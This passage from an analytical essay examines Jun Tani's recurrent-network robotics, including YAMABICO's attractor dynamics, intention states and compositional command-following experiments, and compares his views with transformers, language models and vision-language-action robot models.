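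Tani also put an unexpected obstacle in the robot's way. The predictions went wrong after the second junction. He removed the obstacle as the robot passed the fourth, and the predictions were correct again after the sixth. The network recovered its place without a special routine for when it got lost. But it recovered only after its surroundings had returned to normal, so the test shows that it could recover from a temporary disturbance, but not that it could adapt to a changed workspace. The fixed steering program kept the robot moving throughout, and would have given a finite state machine on the same robot the same help in reaching familiar junctions.

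### Planning a route

To plan, the network has to work backward from a goal to a series of turns. Tani specified the goal as the reading the robot would get there. The planner treated each turn as a number that could take any value between 0 and 1, and adjusted these numbers to reduce the sum of three terms: the difference between the forecast and the goal reading, the distance traveled, and a penalty that pushed each turn toward exactly 0 or 1. While planning, the robot could therefore change a decision gradually, which Tani thinks symbols prevent.

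Improving a plan in small steps can lead to one that is better than similar plans but not the best overall, so Tani added a chaotic search that repeatedly disturbed the plan and let it settle again. One run produced four plans. Two of them, 101 and 00, were nearly optimal, and a third, 01010, included a pointless loop. The fourth, 110, took the robot to the wrong place because the sensor reading there resembled the one at the goal.

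The look-alike problem caused that failure too. The network used its history to recognize where it was, but Tani had described the destination by a single sensation. He concedes that a random search through all the turn sequences would have worked perfectly on a problem of this size. He chose chaos because he expected it to do better on larger problems, though he had no proof.

### The attractor and the history of turns

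To see what the network had learned, Tani ran it without the robot for 2,000 steps of random turns. He discarded the first 100 steps and plotted two of the context numbers against each other. The points fell on a set of short, thin segments. The same segments appeared whatever context the network started with, so they form a global attractor, meaning the network's state moves toward them from any starting point.

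Tani found that each segment corresponds to one junction. Two transitions lead out of each segment, one for each turn, and the network can get from any segment to any other in a finite number of steps. A researcher looking at the plot would see a finite state machine with the segments as its states.

The segments contain more information than such states do, because a point's position within a segment records how the robot got there. The points in a segment form a Cantor set, a set with gaps at every scale. A formula much simpler than Tani's network shows how such a set can store a history. It starts with any number c between 0 and 1 and, after each turn x (0 or 1), replaces c with (c + 2x)/3. If the latest turn was 0, the new number lies in the lowest third of the range, and if it was 1, in the highest third. The turn before that determines whether the number lies in the lowest or highest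 third of that third, and so on. After the turns 0 and then 1, c lies between 0.67 and 0.78, while after 1 and 1 it lies between 0.89 and 1. The middle thirds stay empty, and histories that share their most recent turns end up close together.

The formula also shows how a network can recover from a disturbance. Each shared turn cuts the gap between two different starting values to a third, so even the largest possible error falls below 0.01 after five turns. But the effect of earlier turns shrinks at the same rate, so noise that shifts c by 0.01 can hide differences that lie five or more turns back.

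Tani explains recovery by the pull of the attractor, which returns the network's state to the segments after a disturbance pushes it off. This only ensures that the state matches some junction. To reach the segment for the robot's actual location, the network also needs the sequence of real readings. Tani calls this process entrainment and compares it to coupled oscillators falling into step.

This plot is the basis for Tani's claim that the symbols exist only for an outside observer. Mataric described something similar in Toto, writing that its design "removes the distinction between the control program and the map". Toto's landmarks are discrete, yet no separate program reads them. Tani's network differs from Toto mainly in that it learns the layout through graded changes and stores the history of turns within each state.

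### What the designers had already decided

Tani acknowledged that the branching was pre-programmed. It had already divided the robot's continuous journey into discrete steps, which limits what can be concluded from the attractor. The network ran only at junctions and dead ends, and the workspace had a limited number of them, so it is not surprising that the network's states fell into separate groups.

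The network had to learn how the junctions were connected and which of several similar readings came from which place. Its forecast of the return to the start is good evidence that it did, which is a real achievement for a robot with no map. But the forecast provides no evidence that discrete units can emerge from an uninterrupted stream of sensation and movement.

The steering program's simplifications also made some routes unavailable, because when several new openings appeared at once, the program considered only the one farthest to one side. Tani and Fukumura found that the stable behavior of their figure-of-eight network could break down in more rugged surroundings, where the robot often failed to detect junctions.

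Tani obtained a global attractor in this simple workspace only "after some trial and error", and he expected this to be harder in a complex one. A robot might never visit every part of a larger environment or have time to learn from all its data, and the environment might change after training. He hoped the robot could still find its place in familiar areas and make passable plans from there, but he did not test this. He also did not run a landmark map like Toto's in the same workspace, so the experiment cannot show whether his continuous network recovers better than a discrete one.

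## Where Tani places deep learning

YAMABICO's network had only four context numbers, and a hand-written program found the junctions for it. Deep learning trains much larger networks directly on camera images and joint angles, so it might remove both limits. Tani and White wrote in 2020 that deep learning in robots shows promise for connecting higher cognition with sensation and movement, which they think hybrid systems fail to do. They put their hope in end-to-end learning, which trains the whole path from sensors to motors at once. Levels of processing can then develop within the network's continuous activity, without a designer having to specify an interface between symbols and signals.

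They also count Tani's own work as deep learning, including a humanoid robot experiment he published with Yuichi Yamashita in 2008. The network in that experiment combined fast and slow units. As Tani explained in 2014, each unit has a time constant τ, and at each step it moves roughly 1/τ of the way toward the value determined by its inputs. After ten steps, a unit with τ = 5 has covered about 89 percent of the distance and a unit with τ = 70 about 13 percent. Fast units can therefore follow single movements while slow units keep track of the whole sequence. Tani considers it "almost inevitable" that training will produce a suitable hierarchy in such a network. But the designer has already chosen the time constants and placed the slow units above the fast ones, so training only determines what each level does.

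### An intention that prediction errors can change

Most deep networks learn from their errors only during training. Tani's networks also use them while the robot acts, to adjust the short list of numbers that serves as its intention. His 2014 equation includes this intention state as s:

(Yₜ₊₁, Xₜ₊₁) = f(Yₜ, Xₜ, W, s)

Y is what the robot perceives, X is the network's internal state, W is the set of learned connection weights, and s selects one of the learned patterns of behavior. The network computes the next perception and internal state from the current ones.

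The network uses the same equation to learn, recognize and imagine actions. In training, the learning procedure adjusts W and s together to reduce the prediction error. All actions share W, but each has its own s. To recognize an action, the network keeps W fixed and searches for the s that best reproduces what the robot has perceived. To imagine an action, it takes its own predictions as input in place of sensor readings, as YAMABICO's network did when it forecast a route.

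Suppose s is a single number, the distance in centimeters that the robot predicts its hand will move at each step. It is set to 2, but a person pulls the hand and it moves 3. If each adjustment halves the error, s rises to 2.5 and then to 2.75, so the robot gradually yields to the person.

Tani and White's rule also penalizes intention values far from zero, which keeps the intention from following every disturbance. In the one-number case, the network minimizes (3 − s)²/σ² + s², where σ is the size of error it tolerates. The solution is s = 3/(1 + σ²), or 2.4 when σ is 0.5 and 1.5 when σ is 1. The larger σ is, the less the observation moves the intention. Under simplifying assumptions, this rule is a special case of Karl Friston's free energy principle, which describes perception and action as a trade-off between fitting the evidence and staying close to prior expectations.

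### Commands the robot had not practiced

Tani's group ran its main test of compositionality with a robot arm and five colored cubes. *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (Vijayaraghavan, Queißer et al., 2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025) describes the experiment. The arm could grasp a cube, move it in one of four directions, or put it on a green, blue or yellow cube. The researchers counted these as eight verbs, which they combined with the five colors to make 40 commands. In the main condition, they trained the network on 32 commands, using camera images, joint angles and sentences from the physical robot. The eight held-out commands contained only familiar words, in pairs the network had never encountered.

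The network compresses each sentence into a short vector, which works much like the intention state. During training, a penalty keeps this vector close to the one produced by the part of the network that combines vision and movement. To carry out a command, the network searches for internal states whose predicted images and joint angles lead to the goal.

In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) report a 71 percent success rate on the held-out commands. Choosing one of the 40 commands at random would succeed 2.5 percent of the time, so the network had clearly learned to recombine words and actions. When it failed, it usually chose the wrong color or action.

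Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report prediction errors that make the result look better than this. The average visual error was 0.0196 for practiced commands with cubes in new positions and slightly higher, 0.0249, for new commands. But as the researchers acknowledge, a plan that moves the wrong cube still produces images much like the right ones. They also found that training on 60 percent of the commands was enough when the vocabulary was large, while 40 percent gave poor results with every vocabulary.

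The sentence vectors suggest how the network generalized. Similar actions had similar vectors, with grasping between moving and stacking, and this pattern was largely the same for every color. The vector for a held-out command fell roughly where the pattern predicted. With smaller vocabularies, the pattern differed from color to color, and the network generalized less well.

The researchers scored imagined plans without having the arm carry them out. The network used images of 64 by 64 pixels, in which an error of one pixel could put the gripper several centimeters off, and sharper images would have required several minutes of computation per plan. Earlier networks from the group corrected their internal states continuously as the robot moved, but the researchers say this is practical only with much smaller inputs. The group's main evidence for compositionality therefore comes from a system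 that never had to revise a plan in response to what happened when the robot acted, which is the ability Tani says symbols lack.

Tinker and colleagues used a larger set of commands and let the robot learn by exploring. Their simulated robot resembled a small truck crane, with two wheels, an arm, touch sensors and a 16-by-16-pixel camera. The 180 possible commands, such as "push red pillar left", combined six verbs, six colors and five objects. The robot received one reward for obeying and another, for curiosity, when its network learned something new from the result of an action. It practiced 60 of the commands and then succeeded in 85.1 percent of attempts at the other 120. Without the curiosity reward, it reached only 41 percent in the same time but 80.8 percent after training twice as long, so curiosity mainly made learning faster.

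| Study | Possible commands | Commands in training | Success on held-out commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, smallest vocabulary | 9 | 7 | 57% |
| Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, largest vocabulary | 40 | 32 | 71% |
| Tinker and colleagues, smallest vocabulary | 48 | 16 | 29% |
| Tinker and colleagues, largest vocabulary | 180 | 60 | 85.1% |

Both studies conclude that a larger vocabulary improves generalization. The groups hope that the experience a learner needs grows with the number of words rather than the number of possible combinations. The crane robot's largest vocabulary has 17 words and 180 possible combinations. The experiments don't yet test this hope, because Tinker and colleagues always trained on a third of the combinations, so the amount of training grew in proportion to them. Each verb appeared in an average of four trained commands with the smallest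 vocabulary and ten with the largest, so some of the improvement may come from practicing each word in more contexts.

The robot also heard a "tutor" name whatever goal it had just achieved, even if it had been told to do something else. If this feedback covered the held-out goals, the robot may have heard some of the sentences naming them before the test. Its 85.1 percent would still be impressive, but it would be weaker evidence that the robot could generalize to completely new phrases.

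### Transformers and the group's view of language models

Large language models are usually transformers. *Transformers* (Millière, 2025) describes this architecture as processing sequences by focusing selectively on relationships between their elements, through a mechanism called attention. Earlier networks processed the elements one at a time, as Tani's recurrent networks still do.

In *Comparing Generalization in Learning with Limited Numbers of Exemplars* (2023), Rui Fukushima and Tani trained a transformer and a recurrent network on small sets of examples of attractor dynamics. The transformer generalized much worse. This result is reasonable to cite for robots that learn from a few demonstrations, but it has little bearing on large language models, which learn from vastly more data. The task also favors recurrent networks, because their own activity can settle into an attractor.

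A 2025 commentary by Jeffrey Queißer, Hiroki Oyama and Tani, *How deep will you go?*, is less critical of transformers. It responds to an article by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston on two ways of predicting a long sequence. A deep temporal model, like Tani's network of fast and slow units, keeps slowly changing variables at its higher levels. A transformer predicts the next element directly from the earlier ones. According to Parr, Pezzulo and Friston's reply to the commentaries, *Closing the box* (2025), Tani's group argues that a shallow system can sometimes reproduce features of hierarchical processing if it has many separate factors that provide context for one another. In that case, the number of factors may matter as much as the number of levels.

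This concession weakens any claim that intelligence requires Tani's particular hierarchy. Parr and colleagues go further and accept that the two kinds of model may be mathematically equivalent, because summing over all possible values of a deep temporal model's hidden variables leaves a rule that predicts new data from old data. They add that the conversion loses information, since one cannot tell from the rule which hidden causes produced the data. Sajid and Medrano (2025), in *Dissociating model architectures from inference computations*, support the separation of architecture from method with an experiment. When they imposed a temporal hierarchy on the computations of an already trained transformer, the transformer predicted as well as before with less computation.

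Tani's model and language models both rely on prediction. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) describe next-token prediction as a form of predictive coding, a theory of brain function that Rajesh Rao helped develop and that Tani cites as related to his own model. They think current language models leave out actions, compositional structure and episodic memory. Language models also differ from Tani's model in how they use prediction errors. In ordinary use, a language model's weights stay fixed and it has no intention state for an error to adjust. An unexpected word still affects later predictions because it becomes part of the model's input.

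Tani's group has criticized language models mainly as accounts of human learning. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues write that recent deep learning models "seem to trivialize" the problem of generalization but give little insight into how people develop language. They point out that these models learn passively from huge collections of text, with no access to the sensations and movements that go with the words. They don't deny that the models work well on robots, and they leave open how far the models understand language.

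The unsigned description of OIST's *Workshop on Cognitive Neurorobotics*, which Tani organized in March 2026, makes a similar case. It says that language models perform impressively and may surpass people in some areas, but that their intelligence is "fundamentally different from human cognition" because people develop theirs through a body and other people. The program included a talk on groups of language-model agents and another on foundation models for robots. Tani's own recent talks have mostly been about his experiments. None of the titles in OIST's *Recent Presentations*, which runs to May 2026, mentions language models, and neither does the abstract of his November 2025 keynote in ICONIP2025's *Keynote Speakers*.

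### The objection from language models

Models trained largely on text now combine concepts far more flexibly than any of Tani's robots, and they have solved open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A critic may ask why higher cognition must develop through sensation and movement if a machine can do this without learning to move objects.

How much this objection damages Tani's position depends partly on what happens inside a transformer. *Circuit explained*, a study of how a transformer generalizes compositionally, describes the main steps. The network first turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of real numbers. It then scores each pair of tokens and converts the scores into weights that determine how much information passes between them. If a token's scores with two others are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and if the scores change to 1.9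 and 1.1, the weights become 0.69 and 0.31. A small change in the input causes a small change in the result, unlike in the corridor robot, where one centimeter could switch the label from "wide" to "narrow".

Language models are therefore strong support for Tani's claim that a continuous network can recombine learned parts without a separate program that reads explicit rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument made this look doubtful in 1988, and experiments with a few dozen commands about cubes were too small to settle the question. Language models have shown such recombination on a far larger scale than Tani's robots have. They support only his claim about continuous computation, because they lack his intention state and his hierarchy of timescales.

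The models also weaken the case that discrete symbols are the obstacle. A language model generates a long proof one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its input. Choosing a token discards the alternatives, much as the corridor robot's threshold discarded the exact width of an opening. Yet a model can detect and correct mistakes in its earlier output, because the computation between tokens is continuous and uses the whole text.

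Tani's group uses discrete words too. The cube-stacking network represents each of its 20 words as a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, so all the words are the same distance apart and the network has to learn which commands resemble each other. Parr and colleagues discuss Alex Kiefer's suggestion for how words can acquire more useful distances. If some words or states can easily follow one another and others cannot, these dependencies already make some nearer than others, and the lists of numbers inside a language model may capture this. Symbols could then get a metric from how people use them, without first being tied to a sensor.

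None of this tests Tani's argument about contact with the physical world. A proof about numbers depends on formal relations between them, which are the same whether or not the prover has ever seen three objects. Mathematics is also where symbolic AI had the least trouble with grounding, because numbers don't have to be identified from camera images. A model that proves theorems might still fail to detect that a cup has slipped out of its gripper. Its proofs also don't show whether it has a point of view, or whether people could learn language the way it did.

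The group's strongest reply is still the argument from human learning, although the group's own results complicate it. Tinker and colleagues contrast infants, who generalize from little experience, with language models that need billions of training tokens. Their robot learned from only 60 commands but needed about 1,000 trials for each, or 60,000 in total. They call this slow and suggest giving future robots some perceptual and motor skills before language training.

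### How robot models represent movement

Vision-language-action (VLA) models are a more direct test of the shared metric space. They take in camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands for a robot, so their designers have to decide whether to represent movement as tokens or as continuous quantities.

Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, represented movements as tokens. It divided the range of each component of a movement, such as how far the gripper shifts sideways, into 256 intervals, and output the number of an interval as if it were a word. If the range were 10 centimeters, each interval would be about 0.4 millimeters wide. Training a model to choose tokens this way treats every wrong interval as equally wrong, however far it is from the right one, which is the defect Tani sees in symbols. RT-2 still followed instructions about objects that were absent from its robot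 training data. With intervals this narrow, choosing a neighboring one makes little physical difference, and the model can learn from examples which intervals are close to each other.

In 2024, the company Physical Intelligence designed π0 to produce continuous movements. A language and vision model processes the instruction and the images, and a smaller module starts from random numbers and gradually refines them into a series of up to 50 motor commands. This suits fast, delicate tasks such as folding laundry. It is also closer to what Tani recommends, because the smaller module receives the larger model's continuous internal states instead of a list of symbols.

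Tani's condition also requires the lower level to be able to adjust the higher one. In 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that letting errors from a newly added movement module flow back into the language and vision model slowed training and damaged what that model had already learned. The company blocked this flow and trained the language and vision model on movements expressed as discrete tokens, while the movement module still produced continuous commands. Tani had argued in the 2017 dialogue that errors should pass through the whole system, but the robot learned better with this flow blocked. This may be because an untrained module was attached to a trained model, a problem that would not arise in a network that learns everything together from the start.

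The cube-stacking study also kept language and movement partly separate, using the sentence vector as a narrow connection between them. The model CLIP places pictures and captions in one common space, but Vijayaraghavan and colleagues chose not to do this with language and movement because a robot may need many different trajectories to carry out the same command. A shared metric space in Tani's sense therefore requires a connection through which words and movements can gradually change each other, not a single format for both. The 2025 design allows this change in only one direction during training.
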